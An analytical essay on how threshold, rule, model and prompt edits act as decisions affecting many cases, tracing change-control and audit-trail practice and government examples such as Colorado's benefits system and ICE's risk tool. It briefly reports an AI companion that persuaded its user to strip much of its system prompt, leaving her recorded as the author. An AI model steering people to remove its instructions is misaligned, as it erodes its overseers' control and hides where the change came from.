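# Configuration changes and model updates as decisions: who made them, and what the records show

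## How one change can decide many cases

Organizations use software to decide large numbers of individual cases, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, block a card payment, take down a post or refer a benefit application to an investigator. The outcome for one person, claim, application or transaction is a *case decision*. People first choose how the software will work, for example by setting the score a claim needs for payment, writing the rule that holds back certain transactions, or buying one scoring model rather than another. A choice that fixes in advance how a large number of later cases will go is a *meta-decision*.

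Meta-decisions continue after the system goes live. Staff change thresholds, rules and models all the time, and they usually treat the work as maintenance. One person files a request, another approves it, and a deployment tool puts the new version into operation. Much of this work is *configuration*, which means changing a program's settings without rewriting its code. A single edit can change how thousands or millions of cases are treated, yet the organization often records it as a technical task, without noting that someone made a decision or how many people it affected.

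The idea that one choice can decide many cases is older than the software. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999), in *Second-Order Decisions*, described how people and institutions reduce effort and error by choosing a strategy before individual cases arrive. Sunstein (2023), in a chapter also titled *Second-Order Decisions*, calls this a "meta-choice". Adopting a rule is the clearest example, because a rule is a "full, or nearly full, ex ante specification of results in individual cases". A legislature that requires life imprisonment after three felonies has set the sentence before it knows who the offenders will be. Rules require a lot of thought beforehand and very little when a case arrives. Sunstein recommends them where many similar decisions lie ahead, and accepts that they will be somewhat crude. Delegation takes little thought at the start and leaves the hard work to someone else.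 An organization that automates its cases both writes rules and delegates part of the judgment to a model.

Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, describes the same structure in software. Tan sorts a system's decisions by when they become fixed, from its overall design, through the code and the policy, down to what happens at runtime. A runtime decision applies the current policy to one event. A policy decision, such as choosing an admission threshold or a model's trained weights, generates all the runtime decisions that follow it. Tan also observes that decisions at higher levels are fewer and each has higher stakes. The examples are caches and schedulers, where one bad runtime decision does almost no harm. In insurance or benefits, many decisions also depend on one policy decision, but a single case may matter enormously to one person.

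### An insurer lowers its bar

A hypothetical insurer receives 1,000,000 claims a year. A model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for how safe it is to pay. The software automatically pays claims that score 0.90 or higher and sends the rest to a human handler. Somebody lowers the threshold to 0.85, and 80,000 claims a year move from human review to automatic payment.

A claim with a score of 0.87 used to wait for a handler, but is now paid without review. The new setting treats 80,000 claims differently, and whoever changed it decided all of them at once. Fewer than 80,000 probably end in a different result, because handlers would have paid many of these claims anyway.

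The case log does not record anyone's decision to lower the threshold to 0.85. A claim that scored 0.93 before the change and one that scored 0.87 after it have the same entry, "paid automatically". An auditor who reads the log month by month will see more of these entries after the change, but a mild winter or better photographs from customers could have the same effect.

This arrangement is ordinary. PYMNTS reports in *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* that insurers are already moving claims work to AI systems. According to the legal magazine Counsel, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has been scoring new claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for fraud risk since around 2022. Staff review claims that score above a threshold. A high score in the insurer's system leads to payment instead, but moving the department's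 threshold would likewise change how many claims are handled at once.

Real changes can also be far larger. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) recounts that in January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced it would look proactively only for illegal and high-severity content and rely more on users' reports for lesser violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025. Meta changed several things at once, and the amount of spam varies from quarter to quarter, so nobody can attribute the whole drop to one rule. Unlike the insurer, Meta announced its change publicly.

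### Thresholds, rules, models and prompts

The insurer's edit changed a *threshold*, the score at which a system switches from one outcome to another. Such edits are often routine. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) describes a European payment institution whose operations staff respond to a rise in false alarms by adjusting the model's threshold and the similarity threshold for matching names against sanctions lists. They do not change the rules that implement the law.

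A *business rule* is a condition that the organization itself spells out. At the same payment institution, a payment above a certain amount triggers an extra identity check if it comes from a high-risk country and from a device with an unusual profile. Our insurer might add a rule that sends every water-damage claim in the first 30 days of a policy to a handler. Whoever codes this rule has to decide whether the 30 days run from the signature or from the first premium. *Envisioning a Human-AI collaborative system to transform policies into decision models* (2022) makes the general point that the coded version becomes the "effective" policy, the one most citizens experience, and that errors can slip in unnoticed between the intention and the code. A programmer who resolves such an ambiguity has made a meta-decision, perhaps without realizing it.

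A change of *model* can alter which claims meet a fixed threshold. Suppose the insurer replaces its scoring model with a newer one and keeps the threshold at 0.90. A claim that the old model scored at 0.92 may get 0.88 from the new one and go to a handler.

The last of the four is the *prompt*. If the insurer uses a language model to read customers' descriptions and estimates, it gives the model a *system prompt*, a set of instructions in ordinary language that apply to every case. If an employee adds one sentence telling the model to treat undated repair estimates as missing, thousands of claims may need another letter to the customer. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that organizations should keep prompts as versioned assets and be able to trace every change to a person or system and a time, as they would for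 a retrained model.

How a change is classified depends partly on how engineers built the system. Tan points out that a threshold in a configuration file counts as a setting, while the same threshold fixed inside the compiled program counts as code. The distinction makes no difference to the claimant, but it matters to an investigator because the two edits appear in different records.

### Where the change leaves a trace

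The insurer's change probably left a trace, perhaps several. A *change record* is any entry that documents a change to a system, and four kinds are common. A ticket is an entry in the system where staff request and approve work. A commit is a saved edit in a version-control repository, which keeps every past version of the code. A rules engine, which lets staff edit business rules without programming, usually keeps a history of edits. A *vendor*, the outside supplier of a program or model, publishes release notes.

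| Change record | What it typically holds | What it typically lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | The request, a risk rating, an approver's name, dates | How many cases the change will affect |
| Commit | The exact text before and after, an account name, a time, a short message | Who wanted the change, and when it went live |
| Rules-engine history | Old and new value, the user who saved it, the starting date | The reason, and often the approval |
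| Vendor release note | A version number and a list of features and fixes | The effect on any one customer's cases |

The insurer's ticket might be titled "Update auto-pay parameter" and rated "low risk". Staff request, assess, approve, test and install such changes through a procedure called *change control*. The rating mostly measures risk to the running system, and by that standard it is reasonable, because editing one number is unlikely to crash anything.

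Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that wants to find out why its chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. They note that in many current deployments the relevant facts are scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads. They add that the tools engineers use to track models record technical history well but often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, finds a similar gap in decision records generally. Organizations keep the inputs and the outcome, but less often a record of who applied which rule to get from one to the other, and within what limits.

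A meta-decision is *unlogged*, in the narrow sense used here, if no entry records it as a decision by naming the choice, the person or body that made it, the reason and the cases it would affect. An investigator can often still reconstruct an unlogged change from traces such as a ticket and a commit. A change that nobody recorded at all is a different and worse problem, because there may be nothing to reconstruct it from. This can happen when an administrator edits a live database directly and leaves no history.

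Some software teams record such choices in *architecture decision records*, short documents that set out the context of a choice, the choice itself, its status and its consequences. Brandes considers them the closest thing practitioners have to a proper decision record, though they leave out the authority behind the choice and any way to challenge it. For the insurer, two sentences could record that the review queue had reached six weeks, that the head of claims therefore lowered the bar to 0.85, and that about 80,000 more claims a year would go out without review. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, want organizations to keep broader records, covering the commissioning and design of a system as well as each case, because the records of a case alone do not explain it.

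The case log could also include the identifier of the active rule and a version number, as the payment institution's system does in its explanation of each decision. A reader could then at least tell that two claims were decided under different terms, and look for whoever changed them.

### Author, approver and installer

Several people, or no one, may be responsible for the value 0.85. The *author* writes the change, the *approver* authorizes it, and the *installer* puts it into operation. At the insurer, an analyst might edit the file, the head of claims might approve the ticket, and a script might install the new value overnight. In a small firm, one employee may do all three.

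A vendor can fill any of these roles. If a vendor hosts the scoring model, its engineers write the new version, its managers release it and its servers run it. The insurer's approval may be only a clause in a contract that somebody signed years earlier.

An AI system can also fill these roles. Tan reports that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, now write, verify and deploy parts of other systems, which makes them authors and installers of changes. An AI system also becomes the approver, in effect, wherever the organization lets a change go live once it passes an automated check. Whether passing a check counts as approval is debatable, and Tan would have humans decide the system's purpose and what "correct" means, regardless of how the rest is automated. Tan's distinction between executing a decision and having the authority to change how the system makes it is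 more useful here. For example, an agent that never sees a claim may be free to change the threshold applied to claim scores, even if the model that scores every claim is not.

A name in one of these roles can also mislead. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), on AI agents that propose labels for company data, warns of records that show a person approved a decision but not what that person checked. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) studied people who build or modify their own AI companions, and one participant had removed much of her system prompt at the agent's "strong suggestion". Because she made the edit, an ordinary edit history would list her as its author but not show where the idea came from.

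### Settings that nobody changes

Keeping a setting can be a meta-decision too. Suppose the insurer sends every claim above €2,000 to a handler. As repair prices rise, more claims cross that line each year, and customers with ordinary damage begin to wait for weeks, though the rule has not changed. Tan describes the general mechanism, in which conditions drift away from those engineers last tuned the system for, and a system that can only adjust its existing settings may perform worse without any alarm.

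A manager who considers the €2,000 limit and keeps it has made a choice, as has one who raises it to €3,000. A manager who never thinks about the limit has arguably not made a choice, although claimants wait just as long as if the manager had considered and kept it. Tickets and commits are created only when someone edits the limit, so they can't show whether anyone considered a limit that stayed the same. Meeting minutes might show this, if someone recorded the discussion.

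### Counting who decided each case

Many attempts to measure automation count how many cases people decided and how many machines decided. When the insurer lowers its threshold, the human share in such a count falls by eight percentage points, and 80,000 more decisions are counted as the software's. The count leaves out the person who set the new threshold. A high human share can be just as misleading. At the Department for Work and Pensions, staff review the claims that the model flags. A count of those claims alone would suggest that people are firmly in charge, even though the threshold determines which claims they see.

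The largest public count of this kind comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to submit a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content or account. The European Commission's database lists about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, and classes 43% of the decisions as fully automated. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million statements from eight very large platforms, found that the vast majority of decisions were automatic. Both results measure whether individual decisions were automated, but they cover different sets of platforms, so they need not conflict.

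The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical description of its database of moderation decisions, requires each platform to mark a decision as fully, partially or not automated. It provides no dedicated field for the threshold, the version of the rule, the model, or the person or company that chose them. Platforms could add these details in the free-text fields, but there is little sign that they do. When Brandes examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms, 18 had no free text explaining even why the item fell under the rule. If a platform lowers its threshold for removal, it will submit more statements, but their entries can be the same as before the change.

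## Change control and audit trails, 1980s to 2010s

The ticket that moved the insurer's threshold to 0.85 is part of a procedure that computer departments developed to keep their systems running. IBM described it in a 1980 management manual as a way to control how finished projects moved into *production*, the live system that staff and customers use. A faulty program could stop a payroll run or corrupt a day's transactions, so managers wanted to know what programmers were about to install and how to remove it.

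From the late 1980s a British government agency promoted similar practices through the IT Infrastructure Library (ITIL), guidance on running IT services that companies around the world later adopted. The aim has changed little since. In the current definition, given in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained*, staff assess risks, authorize changes and manage a schedule so that as many changes as possible succeed. According to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, the new version initially left the detailed practice guides unchanged, with revisions due in the second half of 2026.

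### From request to review

*IT Change Management*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), divides the procedure into ten steps, which organizations combine and reorder as needed. At the insurer, an analyst sees that the review queue has reached six weeks and files a request that describes the edit and includes a test plan and a plan for rolling it back by restoring the value to 0.90. A manager weighs the costs, benefits and risks, including any regulatory effect. Once the business side approves the request, it goes to a change advisory board (CAB), a committee of business and IT leaders that can authorize it, reject it or ask for more information.

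Staff then schedule the change and try it in a copy of the system. They might check that a claim scoring 0.87 now goes to payment and that one scoring 0.84 still goes to a handler. This test can pass even if 0.85 is a poor threshold. After installation, a reviewer checks whether what went live matches the plan and whether staff followed the process. If something has broken, staff restore the old version; otherwise they close the request.

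The impact assessment would be a natural place to record that 80,000 claims a year will skip review. The IIA's guide doesn't prevent this, but it is mostly about avoiding disruption and protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. It suggests measuring the change success rate, the share of changes that cause no outage, service impairment or unplanned work. By that measure, the insurer's edit is a success even if the company pays thousands of inflated claims, at least until correcting the problem requires unplanned work.

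The procedure also divides the work among several people, a rule called *separation of duties*. A programmer who could write, approve and install a change alone could redirect payments to a private account without anyone noticing. Traditionally, the person who writes a change does not install it. The IIA also wants approvers not to install changes, and its sample audit program has auditors check that approvers lack the access to do so. A small team can't always separate these duties.

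### Changes approved in advance

ITIL sorts changes into three types so that not every change needs a committee's review. *Change Enablement*, a summary from Metro State University's IT department, describes all three. Staff assess and authorize a *normal change* individually, with more scrutiny where the risk is higher. They install an *emergency change* as soon as possible, for example to end a major incident. A *standard change* is routine and low in risk, and staff can carry it out without a new assessment each time. The department's earlier page, *Change Management*, requires a standard change to have a defined trigger, well-known and proven tasks, and authority given in advance. In the ticketing software that ServiceNow's *Change types* documents, standard changes don't need approval from peers or a change advisory board.

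The insurer could make "update auto-pay parameter" a standard change. The board would have approved the procedure for editing the number, perhaps years ago, and that approval would cover 0.89, 0.85 or 0.40. The ticket would still name the analyst who requested 0.85, but the recorded approver would be someone who never saw the figure.

Other categories of change leave fewer records. The IIA describes *blanket changes*, in which one master ticket covers, say, a month of firewall updates. The *ITS Unit Standard on IT Change Management*, the policy of the University of North Carolina's IT department, adds *operational changes*, which are day-to-day edits that need no outage and don't adversely affect customers or service. The department's board must ensure that staff document every change except these.

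The university defines a change as adding, altering or removing anything that could affect IT services or their users, so moving a threshold would clearly count. But the paperwork required depends on how someone classifies the edit, and that person may consider only its effect on servers. At the insurer, lowering the threshold for automatic payment would seem harmless to customers, but raising it would put thousands of claims into a six-week queue. That should count as an adverse effect, even though no system would go down.

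### Why the records became compulsory

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to require audit trails early, because drug makers were replacing signed paper with electronic records that anyone with access could alter. Its regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, has been in force since 1997. The central provision, eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, requires secure, computer-generated audit trails showing the date and time when operators create, modify or delete records. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the company has to keep the trail for at least as long as the record. If a technician corrects a purity result from 98.1% to 99.1%, an inspector should be able to find both figures.

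The same section requires written policies that hold individuals accountable for what they do under their electronic signatures. The stated purpose is to deter people from falsifying records and signatures. A separate change control clause requires a time-ordered trail of how the system's documentation developed.

Suppose the laboratory instead lowers its minimum purity from 99% to 98%, so that batches it would have rejected now pass. The audit-trail clause covers this edit only if the limit is itself a record that the FDA requires. Even then, the clause doesn't require a reason for the change or a count of affected batches. Buta, in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, complains that quality and IT teams treat the clause as a checkbox, satisfied once they log who changed what and when.

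The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, had a much wider reach. Section 404 requires the management of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and for larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion. The section does not mention tickets or software. Auditors brought both into the assessments because they could hardly trust a computer's figure if anyone might have altered the program that produced it.

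Auditors therefore distinguish application controls, such as a check that stops a program from paying the same invoice twice, from *IT general controls*, which protect all the programs. The IT Governance Institute's guidance on the Act groups the general controls under program development and change, computer operations, and access to programs and data. Change control thus became part of the evidence behind a company's accounts.

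*AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for these audits, allows auditors to use that evidence to reduce testing through a method called *benchmarking*. An auditor tests an automated control once to set a baseline. In a later year, the auditor confirms that the general controls over program changes, access and operations still work, and verifies that the automated control has not changed. The auditor may then conclude that the control is still effective without repeating the earlier tests. A list of each program's last compilation date can help show that nothing has changed. The board considers benchmarking especially suitable for purchased software when the customer cannot alter the source code.

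But a program can stay the same while its results change. The board notes that an automated control may depend on files, tables, data and parameters, and gives the example of an interest calculation that relies on a table of rates. An employee who edits the table changes everyone's interest without changing the program's compilation date. Likewise, if the insurer stores its threshold in such a table, a list of compilation dates would not show the move from 0.90 to 0.85, so a careful auditor would also check the table.

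AS 2201 also addresses controls that no longer suit current conditions, like the insurer's €2,000 limit. The auditor has to renew the baseline after a time, and should consider whether business conditions have changed when choosing the date. The board gives the example of a control designed for positive amounts only, which fails once credits appear in the file. Amendments that take effect on December 15, 2026 do not change the paragraphs on benchmarking.

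### What each record was meant to protect

An auditor under Sarbanes-Oxley looks for material misstatements, which are errors in the accounts large enough to matter to investors. The insurer's accounts can be accurate even if it pays 80,000 claims without review, as long as it records every payment correctly. The new threshold therefore matters to the auditor only if it makes the figures unreliable. The other two kinds of record also have specific purposes.

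| Source of the duty | What it protects | What the record should show | What it need not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIL-style change control | Stable service | The request, its risk, who approved and installed it, the schedule | How many people the change treats differently |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and AS 2201 | Accurate accounts | That controls over program changes work, and that a benchmarked control is the same one the auditor tested | Why the company chose this rule over another |
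| 21 CFR Part 11 | Intact records | When an operator made or altered an entry, and what it said before | Which other cases an edited value will decide |

The IIA does ask for more than names and dates. It says an effective process covers what is changing, why, who requested the change, who performs it and who validates it, as well as possible unintended outcomes and the costs and benefits. A conscientious manager could use these fields to explain the 0.85 threshold fully. But a manager could also give the reason as "reduce review backlog", which justifies the work to the board without explaining why the company accepts more unreviewed payments rather than hiring more handlers.

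The guide nearly acknowledges the problem when it says that "virtually every business decision will initiate a change in the IT environment". If so, the ticket often comes after the decision, and the person who made the decision may be named only in the minutes of some other meeting.

### Business rules engines

In a conventional program, an insurer's rule about water damage in the first 30 days of a policy is part of the code, and only a programmer can change it. A *business rules engine* stores such if-then rules separately from the code and applies them when a case arrives, so claims staff can edit them through a form or table.

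Vendors sold these products as a way out of the IT department's backlog. *Can we trust Business Users?* is by Carole-Ann, who was responsible for steering Blaze Advisor, one such product. She describes the core promise as letting the people who own the business maintain its rules without waiting for IT or relying on IT's interpretation. After ten years of making this case to customers, she still thought it worth asking whether it could work.

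In practice, IT departments often kept control of the final release to production. In *IT and Business Analyst working together*, Boyer (2008) answered a webinar question about how much IT has to be involved if a business user can change and test a rule alone. In the simplest arrangement, he replied, business users edit the rules, deploy them to a test server and run simulations, and IT then freezes a version and releases it to production. *Why Johnny Still Can't Write Rules* complains that companies could change live rules at once but typically don't, because they treat rules projects like any other software and send them through slow change control. IBM published a guide to the release cycle for rules, *Governing Operational Decisions in an Enterprise Scalable Way* (Berlandier, Charpentier and Clark, 2013). These accounts come from vendors and practitioners, and they do not establish what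 share of rule edits took each route.

The insurer's staff could have run a simulation of the edited rule on a test server, using the previous year's claims, and learned that 80,000 of them would skip review. By 2008, at least the companies with such an engine could therefore count the cases a change would affect. Staff had no general duty to copy the result into the ticket.

The engines also keep their own records. Software AG's *Summary of Business Rules Auditing Information* describes a product that stores the time, the project's name and version, the server and a user ID when someone deploys a set of rules. This is good evidence of what went live and when, but the user ID may belong to an IT employee who had no part in choosing the rules. BRCommunity, a publication for rules specialists, recommends a fuller record of who changed what and why, with an analysis of the change's impact and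 a link to the request that prompted it. It adds that most rules systems needed custom work to connect rule changes to change requests.

### Settings that change outside the ticket

Much decision logic sat outside rules engines, in the setup screens of enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, the large packages that companies use for accounting, purchasing and payroll. Ordinary users could often edit it there. In *configuration change management process*, Hare (2011), an auditor and consultant, mentions a client whose end users made significant changes to the configuration of their own module. He was advising the client on controls while it reinstalled the system.

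A later article, *Adding Increased Value* (Hare, 2018), examines one such setting in Oracle's accounting software. The general ledger, a company's main accounting record, receives entries from other modules, such as the one for supplier invoices. A checkbox for each source determines whether its entries are frozen on arrival. If an administrator switches it off, any accountant with access can alter the amounts, change the accounts or delete lines before the entries become final. Many companies have a second person review only manual entries, so nobody there would review the altered ones.

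The records of that checkbox are poor. Hare reports that most ERP systems lack a full history of configuration changes, and that most organizations keep only the dates of a database row's creation and last update. Any edit to the row changes the second date, so an auditor who sees a new date cannot tell whether somebody changed the freeze setting or a neighboring field, or whether there was one edit or 50. An administrator could switch the protection off, alter entries and switch it back on. Management may insist that there was only one harmless change, but the auditor cannot test this and, in Hare's view, must report a weakness in the controls.

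Hare claims that none of his clients had fully understood these problems. He bases this on more than 100 of his own engagements, and his consultancy helps companies fix such problems, so his sample is not neutral. The technical point about update dates does not depend on this claim. Ordinary users have had the same difficulty. In *SoX*, a thread on Oracle's customer forum, an employee of a company newly bought by a US firm asks for help because consultants want every configuration change to be traceable to the change process, which the company can't yet do.

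Changes made in spreadsheets can also bypass the ticket. The IIA notes that employees build their own applications in Excel and similar tools, and that organizations may overlook these projects because they fall below a certain number of working hours. The time an edit takes has almost nothing to do with how many cases it decides, although hours are a sensible way to ration a committee's time. For example, changing a value from 0.90 to 0.85 takes a few seconds but can affect many cases.

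### Whether the approver made the decision

An auditor could fairly object that wherever a company's controls work, the responsible person is already on file. The ticket lists a requester and an approver, the deployment log lists an installer, and separation of duties prevents one person from filling every role. The IIA also recommends detective controls, in which staff compare production changes with the list of approved changes and investigate any that don't match. The approver need not be a technician. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, advises in its change-management paper that an application's users should generally have the main responsibility for authorizing changes to it. At the insurer, that would be the claims department, so the choice of 0.85 belongs there.

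This argument works well for a threshold in a controlled file. An investigator could probably trace the 0.85 to a named manager in an afternoon, without needing a new kind of record. The argument is weaker for Hare's checkboxes and for standard changes. Some later laws go further and require organizations to record the person behind a change.

In *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, Sathyanarayanan (2023), an auditor at the accounting firm BDO, reports that tickets are usually the main evidence of approval and often read like a conversation between engineers. When nobody has written "approved", the auditor has to ask the engineers what they meant. Some approvals happen in chat, and some companies delete their chat logs after 60 to 90 days. Sathyanarayanan also describes code repositories in which engineers can set the required number of reviewers to zero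 and merge their own work, which defeats the separation of duties. He warns auditors not to rely on the ticketing system alone for a list of changes.

An approval with the right name and date doesn't prove that the approver thought about the change. The IIA's sample audit program checks that an appropriate level of management reviewed and approved each change. Its list of common metrics covers successful changes, rollbacks, emergencies and outages, but not refusals, so a board that approved every request unread could score as well as one that debated each of them.

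The best-known evidence on approval boards comes from DORA, a research program on software teams that is now part of Google Cloud. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people about how their organizations release software. It grouped teams by how often they released, how quickly a finished change reached users, how fast they recovered from incidents, and what share of changes degraded the service and needed a fix. Respondents whose organizations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Those with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

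It is easy to read too much into the figure of 2.6. Two of the four measures are about speed, and waiting for a committee almost always takes time. The survey covered a single point in time, so it cannot show whether boards make teams worse or whether struggling organizations set up boards. DORA itself notes that organizations often add approvals after bad releases. Respondents came through mailing lists, social media and their colleagues' networks, and probably worked mostly in places that already knew DORA's preferred methods. The statistical link between approvals and performance also met a looser significance threshold (p < 0.05) than most links in the model (p < 0.001). The result on failed changes is more informative, because boards exist to prevent failures and delay alone would not explain it.

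The survey suggests that outside approvers are not very good at catching technical faults, which makes it harder to assume that a signature reflects careful examination. But it does not measure judgment directly. DORA did not observe boards at work or ask how long members spent on a request. It counted a change as failed if it degraded the service, so a board that stopped an unfair threshold would get no credit for it.

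No newer test appears to have replaced the 2019 survey, and DORA's current guidance, *streamlining change approval*, still relies on it. The guidance explains the result by suggesting that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change and that the approval be stored alongside the code. Organizations now also have to apply this practice to changes written by AI. ITIL has moved in the same direction, and Metro State's summary mentions peer review and automated testing as alternatives to a central board.

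Peer review should give a better record of who wrote and checked a change, but perhaps a worse one of who wanted it. A fellow engineer can confirm that the file now contains 0.85 and that the software reads it correctly, but is unlikely to know whether the company should pay another 80,000 claims without anyone looking at them. DORA would keep boards for business decisions that involve a trade-off and need senior approval. The insurer's threshold is such a decision, but the board would have little reason to ask to review it if the ticket were rated "low risk".

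## Rule changes inside government software, 2002 to 2025

A rule change in a government agency's software raises a constitutional question that the insurer's threshold did not. Legislatures are supposed to decide who receives a benefit or loses their liberty, and officials are supposed to apply those decisions. If the change alters who qualifies, a programmer or manager may have made policy without authority.

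### Whoever edits the system makes policy

The best-known version of this argument is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis. Researchers had long known that police officers, caseworkers and other "street-level" officials shape policy through their judgment in individual cases. Bovens and Zouridis described how officials were losing that discretion to computers. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, an official still handles each case but has to follow the forms on a screen. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, software decides routine cases without an official, and the remaining staff build the system, manage it or answer the public's questions. Their examples were the Dutch agencies that awarded student grants and collected traffic fines.

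Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion in these agencies had moved to the people who designed the systems. Suppose a statute gives a larger grant to students who live away from home, but doesn't say whether that includes students who rent a room from an aunt. The system designer decides for all such students a question that a caseworker would have decided for one student at a time. Bovens and Zouridis worried that nobody was supervising the designers the way courts and parliaments were used to supervising officials.

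Colorado introduced a new computer system for Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits in September 2004. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, according to *Technological Due Process* (2008) by Danielle Citron, an American law professor. One of these rules made the system refuse Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorized.

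The effect on those patients was the same whether a programmer had misread the rule or had meant to change it. Citron argued that such code amounts to a new rule, which the agency has adopted without giving the public the usual notice and chance to object. The Colorado evidence is mostly about mistakes, so it shows that programmers can change policy but does not show that they intended to.

Nurses in Arkansas had used their own judgment to set the weekly hours of home care for people with disabilities on Medicaid. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm instead, which sorted people into groups and assigned each group a number of hours. Many people lost hours, and several sued in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, arguing that the department had never properly told the public that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. The state's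 Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favor in 2017. In 2018 the trial judge struck down the rule adopting the algorithm because the department had not followed the required procedure for public notice and comment.

That ruling concerned how the state adopted the algorithm, but such a system can also go wrong through software errors. In *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, Lecher (2018) reported that a software vendor had mistakenly installed a version that ignored diabetes problems, and that a separate coding error gave wrong results for people with cerebral palsy. A public comment period on the intended rule would not have revealed either mistake.

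### When an edit only carries out the law

Agencies can reasonably reply that most edits make no policy. If a legislature raises an income limit by 3%, someone has to enter the new figure, and asking the public about it would be pointless. Many edits correct errors, which would stay in place during a long consultation. The federal Administrative Procedure Act reflects this by exempting interpretive rules, general statements of policy and rules of agency procedure from notice and comment.

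One way to tell whether an edit is policy is to ask whether the agency could lawfully have chosen a different value. It could not have chosen another income limit, but Arkansas could have given a group 30 hours instead of 25. By this test, an edit's size does not determine whether it is policy.

Courts also consider whether a rule binds the officials who apply it, which is hard to decide for advisory software. If officials can always depart from a recommendation, the agency can argue that each case still gets individual attention and that the program is an aid. Whether officials do depart from the recommendations is then a question of fact.

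### Decisions that the law assigns to an official

Some legislatures have also addressed whether a computer can make a legally valid decision. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act lets the Minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the Minister's control, and treats those decisions as the Minister's own. Section 495B lets the Minister replace a program's decision with one that is better for the applicant if the program was not working correctly.

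*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows why a legislature might want such a provision. A taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive a large interest charge. A majority of Australia's Full Federal Court held that the tax office had not decided to waive it, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching a decision. A provision like section 495A settles that the decisions it covers exist and have legal effect, and it establishes whose they are in law for anyone who wants to challenge them.

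By legal fiction, the Minister is the author of a refusal made under either the old or the new version of a program, whether or not the Minister has heard of either. That is enough for a court that needs a respondent, but it does not identify who chose the rule. An investigator who wants to know why refusals doubled in March still has to look for the person who edited the program.

### How the detention tool turned facts into a recommendation

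The best-documented case of such edits comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and detains people the government wants to deport. Since January 2013, its officers nationwide have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. Evans and Koulish (2020) estimate in *Manipulating Risk* that it guides 350,000 to 450,000 decisions a year on whether to detain or release someone.

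The law requires detention for some of these people, such as those with certain convictions. ICE can hold the others, release them under supervision, or set a *bond*, a sum they pay to go free while their case continues. An immigration judge can review ICE's decision, but only if the person asks, and the wait can last weeks.

An officer interviews the person, and the program combines the answers with records from government databases. It calculates one score for danger to the public and another for the risk of flight. In the first version, a conviction within the past five years added two points to the danger score if the crime's severity was low, four if moderate, six if high and seven if highest. A total of 0 to 4 meant low danger, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high. Ties to the community lowered the flight score. Living with immediate family subtracted one point and having an American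 spouse or child subtracted two, while having no stable address added two.

The two levels together produced one of four outputs: release, detain but allow bond, detain without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which meant the program made no recommendation. For bond cases, the program also proposed an amount, $1,000 for each point of the combined danger and flight scores. The officer then agreed or disagreed, and a supervisor made the final decision. A supervisor who departed from the recommendation had to type in a reason.

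Evans and Koulish obtained the scoring rules for three successive periods. For people whom the law did not require ICE to detain, the recommendations changed as follows.

| Danger | Flight risk | Until January 2014 | January 2014 to February 2015 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
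| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Medium | Bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

The scores contained policy choices from the start. A charge of drunk driving or domestic violence added seven points, as many as an intentional homicide, even though the designers had rated both offenses low in severity. When the same program calculated how much security a detained person needed, it left out the seven points and used the lower severity rating. Evans and Koulish reasonably infer that the extra points reflected ICE's enforcement priorities more than any estimate of danger.

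### The edits of January 2014 and February 2015

The table shows only the last step of the calculation. Headquarters also changed the points assigned to particular facts and the boundaries between the levels, and these edits could combine in ways that are easy to miss.

Before January 2014, a person with a low flight risk and one three-year-old conviction for cocaine possession would have received two points for the conviction. That made the danger level low, and the program would have recommended release. ICE then raised drug possession (other than marijuana) to moderate severity, which made the conviction worth four points, and lowered the top of the low band from four points to three. Either change alone would have left this person in the low band. Together they raised the danger level to medium and changed the recommendation from release to "supervisor to determine".

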